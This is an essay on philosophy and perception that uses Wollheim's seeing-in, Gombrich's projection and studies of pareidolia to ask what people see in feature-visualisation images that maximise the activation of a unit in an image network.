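# Seeing-in and feature visualisation: what people see in images made to excite network units

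## Seeing things in marks, and images made from network units

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one element of the network, called a unit, and a program gradually changes an image until that unit's output is very high. The result is called a maximising image. People can often recognise something in it, such as an eye, a wheel or a patch of fur, and researchers commonly describe the unit by naming what they recognise.

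Philosophers of art have long argued about what happens when someone recognises an absent thing in a marked surface. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim called the experience seeing-in and built a theory of pictures on it. The art historian Ernst Gombrich, writing earlier, put more weight on projection, in which the viewer supplies an expected object to incomplete or ambiguous marks. Neither discussed neural networks, and no philosopher appears to have applied Wollheim's theory in print to images made to excite network units. The theory's implications for these images therefore have to be worked out from its premises.

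*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, describes unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The maximising image for this unit contains a pair of eyes and curved edges that all bend downward. From this image alone, someone might infer that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then ran the procedure again with an extra term that favours differences between the images in a batch. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The researchers changed their description of what the unit responds to from dogs' heads to fur texture, and real photographs that excited the unit broadly supported the change. One of those photographs showed a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

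People can easily confuse a judgement about the image (that the top of a dog's head can be seen in it) with a judgement about the unit (that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads). The extra images and the photographs overturned the judgement about the unit but not the one about the image, where the eyes are as visible as before. This raises the question of what justifies inferring what a unit responds to from what people see in the image. A prior question, from the philosophy of pictures, is whether a dog's head is the right thing to see in that image, the wrong thing, or neither.

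### Making a maximising image

An image network takes an image as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation, written a(x), is the number it outputs for an image x.

A unit can be a single neuron or a channel. A neuron depends on one region of the image, while a channel is a set of neurons that perform the same calculation, one at each position. For a channel, a(x) combines the activations at all positions, for instance by averaging them. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from channels.

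The aim is to find the image with the highest activation:

x* = argmax a(x)

In words, x* is the image for which a(x) is largest. Nobody could try every possible image, so the method uses a mathematical property of these networks. Their outputs are, generally speaking, differentiable with respect to their inputs, which means that a program can calculate, for every pixel value, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Suppose that making one pixel a little redder would raise the activation by 0.002, and that making its neighbour redder would lower it by 0.001. The program makes the first pixel redder and the second less red, each in proportion to its effect, and adjusts all the other pixels at the same time. The effects are now slightly different, so it calculates them afresh and repeats the adjustment. A single step is

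new x = x + s · ∇a(x)

where ∇a(x), the gradient, is the list of all the calculated effects, and s is a small number that fixes the size of the step. The search begins from random noise and stops when the activation is very high. It does not guarantee the best of all possible images. It reaches an image that small changes no longer improve, and a different start may lead somewhere else.

The formula contains no term for dogs or fur. The program only raises the formula's value, and anything a person recognises in the image is a by-product. In practice, this procedure alone tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but in which people recognise very little. Researchers therefore add a prior, which is any constraint that makes the result look more like a natural image.

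### Wollheim on seeing-in

In the first edition of *Art and Its Objects*, Wollheim used the notion of seeing-as to explain how we perceive pictures. The notion comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the duck-rabbit, a drawing that one can see as a duck or as a rabbit. On that account, a viewer sees a canvas as a farmhouse. Wollheim later replaced seeing-as with seeing-in, in *Seeing-as, seeing-in, and pictorial representation* (reissued in 2015), a supplementary essay in the second edition of 1980.

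Van Gerwen's *Introduction* to the collection *Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting* (2001) gives three reasons for describing how we look at pictures as seeing-in rather than seeing-as. First, we can see in a picture that one person is chasing another, but we don't see any piece of the canvas as the chasing. Second, someone who sees a drawing as a rabbit can point to the part she sees as the ears, but a viewer can't always say where on the surface she sees something in a picture. Third, seeing-as appears to make us switch between the canvas and its subject, while Wollheim thought that we see both at once.

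His fullest statement came in *Painting as an Art* (1987), which grew out of lectures he gave in 1984. The central passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) quotes, describes seeing-in as a distinct kind of perception that occurs when a person looks at a surface with enough variation in it, which he calls a differentiated surface. She is visually aware of the surface, and she also discerns something that stands out in front of something else or recedes behind it. Wollheim called this double awareness twofoldness. Its configurational aspect is the awareness of the surface, which in the image for unit 143 consists of curved edges and patches of colour on a flat screen. Its recognitional aspect is the awareness of the absent thing, in this case a dog's head.

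Wollheim came to insist that these are aspects of one experience, distinguishable but inseparable. In 1980 he still described a pair of experiences that occur together, as Newall (2015) points out in *Is Seeing-In a Transparency Effect?* Hills explains the inseparability in a review of *Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting*. I can be aware of a surface in this particular way only by using it to make out absent things, and I can be aware of absent things in this particular way only through a surface that lets me make them out. So neither aspect is quite the same as an ordinary experience of looking at a wall or a dog. Wollheim thought a point-by-point comparison with face-to-face seeing was impossible. He wrote of a boy whom one can see in a stained wall that "we get lost once we start comparing" (quoted in Dilworth, 2002, *Three Depictive Views Defended*).

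Kendall Walton complained that it is hard to know what "two aspects of a single experience" means, and John Hyman that Wollheim never explains how to count experiences. Flinn (2026), in *The Unity of Pictorial Experience*, proposes counting them by how they seem to the person having them. An evening at the ballet divides into seeing the dancers and hearing the orchestra, even if each affects the other, but seeing a castle in some brushstrokes does not divide in that way. Flinn explains this by proposing that the two kinds of awareness are converses of each other, roughly as buying and selling are, so that being aware of seeing something in one way already is being aware of seeing something else in the other. This account goes beyond anything Wollheim wrote. It shows that his description of the experience is coherent, but it cannot persuade a reader who doubts the description, because it starts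 from it.

Seeing-in does not depend on pictures. Wollheim's favourite illustration was Leonardo da Vinci's advice to look for landscapes, battles and grotesque faces in the stains on old walls. Newall adds the examples of seeing a landscape in a cloud and a face in an inkblot. Newall notes that these experiences are also twofold, because we still see the blot's colour and outline while we see the face. Wollheim held that the capacity for seeing-in is innate, and an earlier draft of Newall's paper, *Seeing-In Is a Transparency Effect*, highlights his phrase "biologically grounded". In Hills's summary, people would have had such experiences even if nobody had invented painting.

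People could see things in surfaces before they made pictures, and Wollheim told a story to explain how the one leads to the other. In a community whose members already see things in surfaces, somebody marks a surface and intends the others to see a particular thing in it, such as a bison. If they can see a bison there, the community begins to count seeing a bison as correct and seeing something else, or nothing, as incorrect. From then on the surface represents a bison. Wollheim meant the story to show which ingredients depiction needs and in what order they come, not to describe prehistory.

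The art historian Michael Podro disagreed that seeing things in stains is continuous with seeing them in pictures. Hills reports that Podro thought our awareness of a painting's surface always includes some sense of how the marks were made, including how the artist held the brush and what he was trying to do with the paint. We have no such sense when we see a camel in a cloud. If Podro is right, seeing a subject in a picture differs in structure from seeing an animal in a cloud, rather than being the same experience with a rule added. Maximising images would then be hard to classify. A viewer who knows how they are made may see the marks as traces of an optimisation, but she can hardly follow that process as she follows a brushstroke. A viewer who does not know the method has even less to go on.

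### What makes one thing the right thing to see

Seeing-in is not enough for depiction, because people can see a thing in a surface that is not a picture of that thing. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, gives two examples. We may see an object in a chance stain on a wall, but the stain depicts nothing. Someone may also see a friend's face in a portrait by the Florentine painter Pontormo, but the portrait depicts the nobleman who sat for it, not the friend, who was born centuries later.

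Wollheim dealt with both cases by adding a standard of correctness, which is whatever makes one thing the right thing to see in a surface. For him the maker's intention sets it. Newall states the resulting theory as a pair of conditions. A surface X depicts an object Y if and only if

1. viewers can see Y in X, and
2. the maker of X intends viewers to see Y in X.

The stain meets the first condition, since people can see things in it, but not the second, because nobody made it and so nobody intended anything by it. Pontormo's portrait meets both conditions for the nobleman. It meets only the first for my friend, whom I can see in it although Pontormo did not intend that. His intention sets a standard, so seeing my friend is a mistake, at least if I am trying to see what the picture depicts. The stain has no such standard, so a person who sees a battle in it is no more right or wrong than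 a person who sees a horse.

The first condition limits the role of the maker's intention. In his 1980 essay *Seeing-as, seeing-in, and pictorial representation*, Wollheim says that the standard selects only from the perceptions possible for a viewer with the relevant skills and beliefs. If an artist is so clumsy, ignorant or unlucky that nobody can see in the work what he meant them to see, there is no correct perception of the work and it represents nothing.

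In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone sorts Wollheim's examples by what the standard of correctness settles. It can settle what kind of thing a picture depicts. Some art historians have seen a sleeping dog at the feet of a saint in a sixteenth-century engraving, but closer attention shows that the animal is a lamb. It can also settle which individual is depicted. Wollheim said that, after too many old films, he might look at Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII and see the actor Charles Laughton, who had played the king. Terrone adds that the standard can settle which features the subject has. Viewers who understand Parmigianino's painting of the Madonna do not conclude that she had the very long neck it shows, and they do not think that people in black-and-white photographs are grey. This addition is useful for maximising images, which may contain something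 like a dog in colours and arrangements that no dog has. Somebody who takes such an image to be about dogs needs a standard to decide which of these oddities to attribute to the dog and which to ignore.

Philosophers have raised several objections to the appeal to intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares pictures with speech. A sentence can mean something other than what its speaker meant, and it is hard to see why the same could not be true of a picture. Dominic Lopes raised a subtler difficulty about Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*, for which Hendrickje Stoffels, the painter's companion, probably posed. Rembrandt presumably intended viewers to see both women, yet the painting is primarily a picture of Bathsheba, and intention alone does not seem to explain this priority. Newall replies that the standard only has to separate what a picture depicts from what it does not, and that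 the priority can be explained by the fact that the depiction of Bathsheba depends on the depiction of the model.

Newall argues that intention matters because handmade pictures are reliable guides only to what their makers meant to convey. People use them to communicate, and a standard based on intention serves that use. The standard is close to a convention, though not an arbitrary one, and others are conceivable. Newall imagines a community in which painters put their images to a popular vote. Each voter writes down one thing she can see in the picture, and the winning answer becomes its subject. No actual culture seems to work like this, because it would give up what makes pictures useful. If nine people in ten say they see a dog's head in a maximising image, that establishes that a dog's head is easy to see there, but it does not by itself make a dog's head the correct thing to see.

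Wollheim's second condition fits maximising images badly. A researcher makes them on purpose, but her intention is to raise an activation, and she usually runs the procedure because she does not know what will be visible in the result. She did not intend anyone to see the top of a dog's head in the image for unit 143, so on a strict reading of Wollheim, the image no more depicts a dog's head than the stain depicts a face. This reading may be too strict, since most philosophers accept that a snapshot can depict a passer-by whom the photographer never noticed, and some conclude that something other than intention sets the standard for photographs.

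### Gombrich on projection

Gombrich came to these questions from art history and from six years of wartime work in the BBC's Monitoring Service. In *Art and Illusion* (1960), based on lectures he gave in Washington in 1956, he asked how marks on a flat surface come to look like things. The monitors listened to foreign broadcasts that were often barely audible, and might have only a few scraps of speech on a wax cylinder. To make out the words, a monitor had to know what the speaker might say, choose some likely words, and try them against the noise. Once she had settled on a reading, the noises seemed to fit it and she no longer noticed that she was contributing anything. Gombrich wrote that "expectation created illusion". The effect was so strong that the monitors made it a rule not to tell a colleague their own interpretation when they wanted an independent check.

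He thought that looking at pictures works in a similar way, and called the process guided projection. The chapter "The Image in the Clouds" follows painters who learned to exploit it. Giorgio Vasari wrote that Titian's late paintings look like crude strokes and blobs up close but perfect from a distance. Joshua Reynolds said much the same of Gainsborough's portraits, and suggested that their lack of finish helped the likeness because people who knew the sitter imagined the rest. But he also thought that people who had never met the sitter would each imagine a different face, and would all be disappointed when they met the original. The Impressionists left even more to the viewer, since the direction of their brushstrokes no longer follows the form of the thing or helps the viewer find it.

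Gombrich says projection requires two things: the viewer must have no doubt about how to fill the gap, and there must be a "screen", an empty or ill-defined area to project onto. Maximising images have plenty of ill-defined areas. It is less clear whether viewers know how to fill them, and this probably varies between viewers. The monitors Gombrich describes avoided telling a colleague what they thought they had heard, so that it would not influence what he heard. A researcher who has already been told that a unit responds to dogs may be influenced in the same way when looking at its images.

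Projected guesses still have to be checked against the evidence. Monitors who could hear any words they liked in the noise were useless, and Gombrich says that a good one had to keep trying alternatives and be ready to admit defeat. Briscoe (2018), in *Gombrich and the Duck-Rabbit*, shows that Gombrich applied this idea to vision generally. The pattern of light that reaches the eye is compatible with many different scenes, so the visual system guesses at one and tests the guess against what comes next. Somebody waiting for a number two bus projects a "2" into the distant blur and finds out whether she was right when the bus arrives. Gombrich called the assumptions a viewer contributes the beholder's share, which grows when the input is vague, as with a blurred painting. Briscoe notes that this idea is close to recent theories on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input.

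A guess about the blur at the bus stop can be checked against the bus, but there is no dog behind the maximising image for unit 143, and looking longer will not reveal one. The researchers at *Distill* did follow Gombrich's procedure, since they treated an interpretation as a hypothesis, gathered more evidence and gave up the hypothesis. But the hypothesis was about the unit, and the evidence came from other images. For Gombrich's projection to be right or wrong in the case of a maximising image, somebody has to specify what it should be checked against.

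### Canvas and subject: both at once, or by turns

Gombrich also held that a viewer cannot attend to a painted surface and its subject at the same moment. He wrote that to understand a painted battle horse "is for a moment to disregard the plane surface", and added, "We cannot have it both ways." He compared this to the duck-rabbit drawing, which we can see as a duck or as a rabbit, switching quickly with practice, but never as both at once. Readers have usually concluded that, for Gombrich, we alternate between seeing the canvas and seeing the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he does not say so explicitly, but his remark about the battle horse, which Briscoe quotes at length, comes close enough to make that reading fair.

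Wollheim answered in 1963 that seeing a horse in a canvas is not comparable to seeing the duck-rabbit. We cannot see the drawing as a duck and a rabbit at once because those interpretations are incompatible. But we can see a flat surface and also see a horse in it, so the duck-rabbit gives no reason to think that we must choose between canvas and horse. Lopes later made the same objection, noting that the canvas and the horse should be compared to the drawing's lines and the duck, and nobody has to lose sight of the lines to see the duck.

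This disposes of Gombrich's analogy, but it does not establish that we see both, and Wollheim offered two further arguments for that. When we walk past a painting, its subject does not appear to distort as a real scene would if we saw it from those angles. Wollheim's explanation is that we stay aware of the surface and allow for its slant, an idea that *Is Twofoldness Necessary for Representational Seeing?* (Nanay, 2005) traces to Maurice Pirenne and Michael Polanyi. He also argued that we could not admire how Titian or Manet uses a stroke of paint to produce an effect unless we saw the stroke and the effect together, just as we could not appreciate poetry without hearing the sound of the words while grasping their meaning.

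Both arguments have weak points. Newall denies that the subject's appearance stays the same as the viewer moves. When we move to the side, figures in a painting seem to grow thinner and to turn so that they keep facing us, much as the eyes of some portraits seem to follow people around a room. The argument from appreciation covers only viewers who care how a picture achieves its effects. Briscoe defends Gombrich more directly. If a viewer saw both the surface and the depicted scene, the same part of her visual field would be filled by an opaque flat surface and by a scene in depth, and these do seem to be incompatible interpretations. Briscoe's compromise is that seeing depth in a picture excludes awareness of some properties of its surface but not all. Dilworth thinks that Gombrich and Wollheim can both be right if we distinguish the physical object, the picture and the subject matter, where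 Wollheim distinguished only surface and subject.

The best-known objection to Wollheim comes from trompe l'oeil, painting that deceives the viewer into taking the painted thing for a real one. Gombrich retells the ancient story of Zeuxis, who tried to lift a curtain from his rival Parrhasios's panel and discovered that the curtain was paint. As long as Zeuxis was deceived, he was not aware of a painted surface. His experience was not twofold, so by Wollheim's definition he was not seeing a curtain in the panel. If depiction requires seeing-in, the panel did not depict a curtain. Wollheim accepted this conclusion, but Lopes and Jerrold Levinson thought it absurd, since the painting seems a very clear case of depiction.

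Levinson extended the objection to ordinary pictures such as passport photographs and postcards. He argued that people who glance at one take in its subject and pay no attention to its surface. Hills replies that viewers with no interest in the surface may stop attending to it but still be aware of it. Nanay makes a similar point. Someone asked to touch a house on a postcard of Rome touches the card, whereas she would try to reach into the street if she were unaware of the surface. Nanay also distinguishes two things that Wollheim called twofoldness. The first is awareness of both the surface and the object, which is necessary for seeing anything in a picture. The second is attention to both the object and the way the picture presents it, which only aesthetic appreciation requires. The cracks in the paint of an old portrait belong to the surface but not to the way the sitter is presented,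 so a viewer can notice the surface without attending to how the picture presents the sitter.

The trompe l'oeil objection has little force for maximising images, because nobody mistakes one for a real dog. Levinson's passport photographs are a closer comparison. A researcher who quickly gives short labels to hundreds of maximising images may hardly attend to the marks. On Nanay's account she still sees objects in the images, as long as she registers a surface, which she surely does. Someone who sides with Gombrich against Wollheim still needs a way to tell correct from incorrect perceptions. As Newall shows, theories of depiction that replace seeing-in with something else must also account for the difference between the stain and the portrait, and their defenders too have adopted a standard of correctness.

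### Two misstatements of Wollheim's account

In Wollheim's theory, seeing-in includes both seeing a dog in a cloud and seeing one in a painting. His 1980 essay treats the seeing appropriate to representations as one kind of seeing-in, distinguished by a standard of correctness. Showing that people see things in maximising images therefore does not settle whether the images depict anything. That depends on whether a standard of correctness applies to what people see in them.

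The other misstatement is that, on Wollheim's account, viewers project resemblances onto a surface. The idea that projection explains how we see things in marks is Gombrich's. Wollheim used the word in his theory of expression, which van Gerwen summarises, to explain how a landscape can strike us as melancholy. Wollheim also does not base depiction on resemblance. According to the publisher's description of the collection *Wollheim, Wittgenstein, and Pictorial Representation*, his thesis is that seeing-in, not resemblance, is the core of pictorial representation. Other philosophers do rely on resemblance, in different ways. Hyman holds that shapes on a picture's surface match the outlines of the things it depicts from a given point of view, regardless of what anyone experiences. Robert Hopkins keeps the word "seeing-in" but defines it as an experience of likeness in outline shape, which Wollheim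 declined to do.

The difference affects what would count as evidence that an image depicts a dog. On a theory like Hyman's, one could in principle measure the shapes in a maximising image and compare them with the outline of a dog. On Wollheim's theory, that comparison would not answer the question, because depiction depends on whether suitable viewers can see a dog in the image and whether anything makes that the correct thing to see.

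### Four views of maximising images

People can accept Wollheim's conditions and still disagree about what happens when someone recognises an object in an image that a program made to excite a unit. There are at least four positions, and some can be true together, either of different images or of the same one.

- People read objects into maximising images as they read them into inkblots, and no standard makes one reading better than another.
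- The unit itself makes one reading right, in the way that the scene in front of the camera does for a photograph.
- The recognisable object comes from the prior, which pushes the result toward the look of natural images whatever the unit responds to.
- Maximising images are samples of what excites a unit, as a swatch is a sample of cloth, and they are not pictures of anything.

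## The view that people read objects into the images as into inkblots

A person who sees a dog in a maximising image may be doing what people do with an inkblot, finding a familiar thing in marks that nobody made to show it. One reason for this view is that nobody intended the viewer to see a dog. Dorsch (2016), in *Seeing-In as Aspect Perception*, reports that Wollheim gave the same reason for denying that clouds and marks on walls depict what we see in them. The other reason is that the forms in these images are ambiguous, and people find objects in ambiguous forms so readily that the dog may come entirely from the viewer. If so, there is no right thing to see in the image, just as there is no right thing to see in a cloud.

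No author seems to have defended the view in this form. Offert (2017) comes closest in *I know it when I see it*, arguing that a network's internal states have no equivalent among human concepts. Anyone who describes these states has to borrow human concepts, which biases the interpretation. Offert therefore advises researchers who want an intuitive reading to look at many images rather than one. Offert's claim is weaker than the inkblot view, because a borrowed concept may still fit roughly, whereas on the inkblot view there is nothing for it to fit.

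### Faces and letters in pure noise

Psychologists call the experience of seeing a face in a cloud or a socket pareidolia. Some study it with pure noise, so that there is no object in the image to find. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, showed 699 students 480 images made by scattering dark blobs of three sizes at random. Some students looked for faces and others for letters. In the first practice trials, half the images did contain a face or a letter, clearly at first and then faintly. The researchers then left the targets out without telling the students. Each image stayed on the screen for at most 600 milliseconds. In the main experiment, where every image was noise, the students reported a face on 32% of trials and a letter on 36%. A third group, which looked for faces in the same noise with an oval drawn on it, reported one on 36%.

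All three groups looked at the same 480 images, apart from some rotation and mirroring, so whether students reported seeing a face or a letter in the noise depended on what they were looking for. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, the vast majority were convinced that some of the images had contained targets. The percentages are less informative than they seem, because the instructions had encouraged students to report a target about half the time. CBS News reported similar rates, 34% for faces and 38% for letters, from a brain-scanning study in which researchers told twenty people that half the images contained a face or a letter.

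To find out what in the noise prompted the reports, Rieth and colleagues used reverse correlation. For each pixel position p they calculated

C(p) = the correlation, across the 480 images, between the brightness of pixel p and the proportion of students who reported a target

Psychologists call the values of C, laid out as a picture, a classification image. If students had answered at random, C would be close to zero everywhere. If they had reported a face more often when the noise was dark where an eye would be, C would be negative there. For letters, the classification image had dark patches in the centre. For faces without the oval, the patches were scattered, with a bias to the left, and did not look like a face. With the oval, they fell roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. The researchers think that students without the oval found faces in many different places, which blurred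 the average, and that the oval kept the faces in the same place.

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, had earlier applied reverse correlation to people looking for one particular thing. Their observers firmly believed they saw a letter S in white noise or, in another experiment, a smile on a face, and the analysis recovered an image of what they had been looking for. In later work by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, described on the website cogsci.nl, the responses of each of five people to noise produced a recognisable "ghost face". Since the noise contained no face, the ghost face reflects the viewer's expectations. A defender of the inkblot view can argue that the labels people give to maximising images are likewise data about the people.

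Expectation matters most when an image is hard to make out. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) asked 74 people to detect a walking human figure in displays that contained either a walker or scrambled motion, under four levels of visual noise. They told some participants that 75% of the displays would contain a walker and others that 25% would, although the true figure was always 50%. The people who expected more walkers said "yes" more often, and the gap was widest at the highest level of noise. One would expect this result from Gombrich's account of the beholder's share.

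These experiments all told people what to look for. In *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of someone looking at an unlabelled maximising image. They gave 81 people five minutes with each of four images, three photographs and one field of white noise, and asked them to draw and name everything they could see, apart from the objects actually in the photographs. The median was nine things per image, and individuals ranged from 2 to 42. White noise produced about as many as the photographs did. Nearly 40% of the things named were animals. If people see animals this easily when no network is involved, some of the animals they report in maximising images may need no explanation in terms of the unit. But the researchers told participants to let their imagination run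 free, so some of the drawings may be inventions rather than things they saw.

### Agreement without an author

Agreement about what an image shows does not by itself refute the inkblot view. The psychologist Lindsay Peterson compared the faces that people see in objects with those they see in noise. *Do you see faces in the clouds?* (Melville, 2026) reports that participants consistently saw a young, happy face in the zip and buckles of a handbag, while in the noise they saw Buddha, angels, demons and dragons. Yet even in the noise there was some agreement, as participants leaned heavily towards male faces and more than a fifth saw an angry one. Peterson's explanation is that people store a template of a basic human face, which resembles a man's. According to the abstract of the study, *Facing your expectations*, 40 people took part in the comparison with objects and 30 in a second experiment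 with moving noise, which gave similar results.

People agree about the handbag and the noise for different reasons. A handbag has parts arranged roughly like a face, and nearly everybody responds to the arrangement. Saurels, Robinson and Taubert (2025), in *Increased susceptibility to the face pareidolia illusion in Visual Snow syndrome*, tested 132 people who constantly see flickering dots across their visual field and 104 people who do not. Those with the syndrome saw faces in objects more readily, but the two groups ranked the objects in much the same order. Such agreement does not mean that the handbag depicts a smiling face. Noise contains no face-like arrangement, or hardly any, so agreement about the sex of the face has to come mainly from the viewers.

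Even in noise, what people see depends partly on the image. Balas and Westrick (2026), in *Adults' and Children's Face Pareidolia in Symmetric Noise*, recall their earlier finding that adults reported fewer faces when the noise had a steeper power spectrum, which means more coarse variation relative to fine detail. Adults also reported fewer faces when the noise was filtered to leave only horizontal or vertical structure. Many priors change the balance of coarse and fine detail in a maximising image, so they could change how often people see things in it, whichever unit the researcher chose.

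All of these studies rely on people's reports of what they saw, and Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, give a reason for caution. They scanned the brains of nine people who believed that half of the noise images contained a face. The participants reported a face in 23.5% of the images on average. In four of them, the brain areas that respond to real faces were more active when they reported a face than when they did not. In the other five, those areas showed no difference, even by a very lenient statistical test, though the two groups reported faces equally often. The researchers suspect that only some participants really detected faces and that the rest gave the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Nine people is a small sample, and a missing brain signal does not prove a missing experience. *Anomalous visual experience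 is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, by contrast, reports that people with more vivid mental imagery saw more faces in noise, and that a bias towards answering "yes" did not explain the link. Still, anyone who collects labels for maximising images has the same difficulty as Zimmermann and colleagues, because a person who has to say what an image shows can answer "dog" without having seen one.

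### The texture and the dog

A viewer who does see a dog may stay aware of the swirling texture at the same time, as Wollheim would expect, or lose sight of it for the moment, as Gombrich would. She might also suffer an illusion and believe that a dog, or a photograph of one, is there. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these possibilities with maximising images, so the evidence has to come from similar cases and from how the theories define their terms.

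Doctors who test for pareidolia separate illusion from seeing-in, although they do not use Wollheim's term. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease* describes a test with forty noise images, eight of which contain a face. If a patient says "It looks like a face", the examiner asks whether there is an actual face in the noise or only something that looks like one. The response counts as pareidolia only if the patient says there is an actual face. *The Pareidolia Test* has the same rule for blurred photographs of scenes. A researcher who says that the image for unit 143 looks like the top of a dog's head is giving the kind of answer that would not count as pareidolia.

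By this rule, most of the students in *Faces in the mist* did have an illusion, since they believed that the experimenters had hidden faces in the noise. People who see a camel in a cloud usually make no such mistake. This weakens the comparison that the inkblot view relies on, because researchers who look at a maximising image know that nobody has hidden a dog in it. An experiment on mistaken detection cannot establish what those researchers experience. The drawings that Göbel and colleagues collected are a better comparison, because their participants knew that they were supplying the objects.

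Gombrich also used "illusion" in a weaker sense. Briscoe attributes to him the view that a picture gives us an experience of depth "akin" to a visual hallucination, even though we do not believe the scene is there. In this sense, a maximising image may produce an illusion whenever a muzzle seems to stand out from the fur around it. Probably only some maximising images do this. Dorsch argues that awareness of depth distinguishes seeing a surface as a picture from seeing it merely as a flat surface, and that very little depth is enough, as when a black circle appears to lie in front of a white ground. A viewer might find neither figure nor ground in an even, woven-looking image and still call it "fur" because its texture resembles fur. On Dorsch's account, she would have recognised a texture without seeing anything in the image, and we cannot tell from labels alone how often this happens.

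Alternation between seeing the texture and seeing an animal is easy to confuse with two other changes in what a viewer sees. Dorsch mentions that when we move very close to a painting and look at one small part of it, we may stop seeing that part as depicting anything. The same could happen to someone who zooms in on a maximising image, and Wollheim could accept it, since his claim concerns the moments when the viewer does see the dog. A viewer may also switch between two animals in the same patch of the image. Briscoe cites the neuroscientists David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis for the principle that conflicting visual interpretations never reach awareness together, so everybody should expect this kind of switching. It would be another case like the duck-rabbit, and would not show whether the texture disappears when an animal appears.

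An experiment could come closer to an answer by having viewers hold down a key for as long as they saw a dog, while the experimenter occasionally made a slight change to the colour or direction of the texture in the same region. If viewers missed the change much more often while they saw the dog, this would support Gombrich's position. A defender of Wollheim could reply that they had been aware of the texture without attending to it, a distinction Nanay draws for ordinary pictures. Dorsch notes that Wollheim seemed to be making a claim about attention in 1980, so the result would count more heavily against his early view than against his later one.

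Until somebody runs such an experiment, twofoldness seems the most likely description of how people see maximising images that contain a recognisable object. In these images, unlike in most paintings, the texture often interferes with the object. For example, a dog's fur may continue where its head should end, or an eye may appear where no eye belongs. A viewer who notices that the dog looks wrong is almost certainly still aware of the marks that make it look wrong. But she might instead be noticing a strangely shaped dog, so the argument is suggestive at most.

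### Knowing the label before looking

Wollheim held that seeing-in is permeable to thought, meaning that a person's thoughts can change what she sees in a surface as well as what she says about it. *Seeing depicted space (or not)* (2018) uses this claim to explain how we see empty space in pictures. Empty space does not seem to have a look of its own in the way a chair or a tree does, so it is hard to explain how we see it by saying that the picture reproduces its look. The viewer's thoughts may help her see it.

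A viewer of maximising images often brings ideas to them. She may know that a unit belongs to a late layer of a network that sorts photographs by object, or she may have read "dog head detector" above the image. Wollheim has no objection to informed looking, and he thinks the right viewer of a painting often needs to know something about it. But that knowledge helps her see what the painter intended, whereas the label on a unit is often an earlier researcher's guess, based on the same image or a similar one. A second viewer who sees a dog after reading the label has not independently confirmed the guess. Gombrich warned that when we are too keyed up "the slightest stimulus will produce an illusion", in a passage that Briscoe quotes.

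The University of Toronto says, in its account of the brain-scanning study with faces and letters, that expectations can lead people to see different things. Goldsmiths' *Expectation key to seeing faces in 'noisy images'* says the same of faces in white noise. Neither study used maximising images. No published experiment seems to have shown a maximising image to three groups of viewers, one given the accepted label, one a false label and one no label, and asked what they saw. If people saw the object named by the false label as easily as the one named by the accepted label, the inkblot view would have strong support.

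In one published case, two researchers misread maximising images they had made for the output units of InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Each output unit corresponds to one category, so they knew which category each image was made for. In the images for "sunglass" they saw glasses entangled with parts of bodies, and landscapes reflected in the lenses, which they took to be deserts. They then examined the photographs from which the network had learned the category. Many were close-ups of a kind popular with amateur photographers and picture agencies, in which the lenses reflect the surroundings or the photographer. The reflected landscapes therefore had a basis in the photographs, but the deserts did not, and the researchers later called them "a chimera".

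The deserts fit Gombrich's account of projection well. The lenses provided the ill-defined area that he called a screen, and someone who knows that sunglasses reflect their surroundings has a good idea of how to fill it. The researchers do not explain why they thought of deserts. Perhaps sunglasses make people think of hot, bright places. Either way, the researchers saw something more specific than the marks could support.

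The same researchers saw people behind the fence in a maximising image for the category "fence". Among the 1,300 photographs in that category, they found a few of people confined behind fences. The photographs therefore supported one surprising detail and undermined another, and the researchers could not have told which was accurate by looking harder at the maximising images. The inkblot view explains why they saw deserts, but it has more trouble explaining how they found out that they were wrong. Someone who sees a desert in a damp stain has no photographs to consult, because nothing would make that reading correct or incorrect.

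Offert discusses images that Gabriel Goh generated from a network that Yahoo had trained to detect pornography. The images that the network rated least pornographic all had a pastoral quality, with hills and streams, and Goh concluded that the harmless training examples had probably included such scenery. That is plausible, but Yahoo had released the network without its training photographs, so Goh had no direct way to find out whether the hills, like the deserts, came partly from the viewer.

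### What the view predicts, and a reply

If viewers supply the objects, they should either disagree about what they see or share a bias, such as a readiness to see animals, and agree on something that has no connection with what the unit responds to. Disagreement is easy to detect by showing the same image to many people who know nothing about the unit. Agreement that comes from a shared bias looks just like successful interpretation until somebody measures the unit's response to other images. In either case, knowing what people see in a maximising image would not help anyone predict which photographs excite the unit.

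The obvious reply is that the unit shaped the image, whereas a stain on an old wall would have looked the same whatever any network or person responded to. The program strengthens fur-like strokes if they raise the unit's activation and weakens them if they lower it. Another unit would usually have led to a different image, even with the same starting noise and the same prior.

In reverse correlation, psychologists average the noise images in which a person reports a face, and the result shows something about what that person was looking for. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) notes that researchers have also used white noise to recover the templates by which image classifiers recognise their categories. Feature visualisation reaches a similar end by following the gradient instead of averaging responses to noise. A maximising image is therefore more like the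 averaged image than like the noise that went into it. Somebody else who sees a face in the averaged image has found something that is in it, a trace of what the first person had in mind.

This reply refutes the claim that the viewer contributes everything, but it does not show that the viewer names the right object. Unit 143 shaped its own image, yet the dog's head that people see there was a poor guide to what excites the unit. The unit may determine the marks while the viewer groups them into a head.

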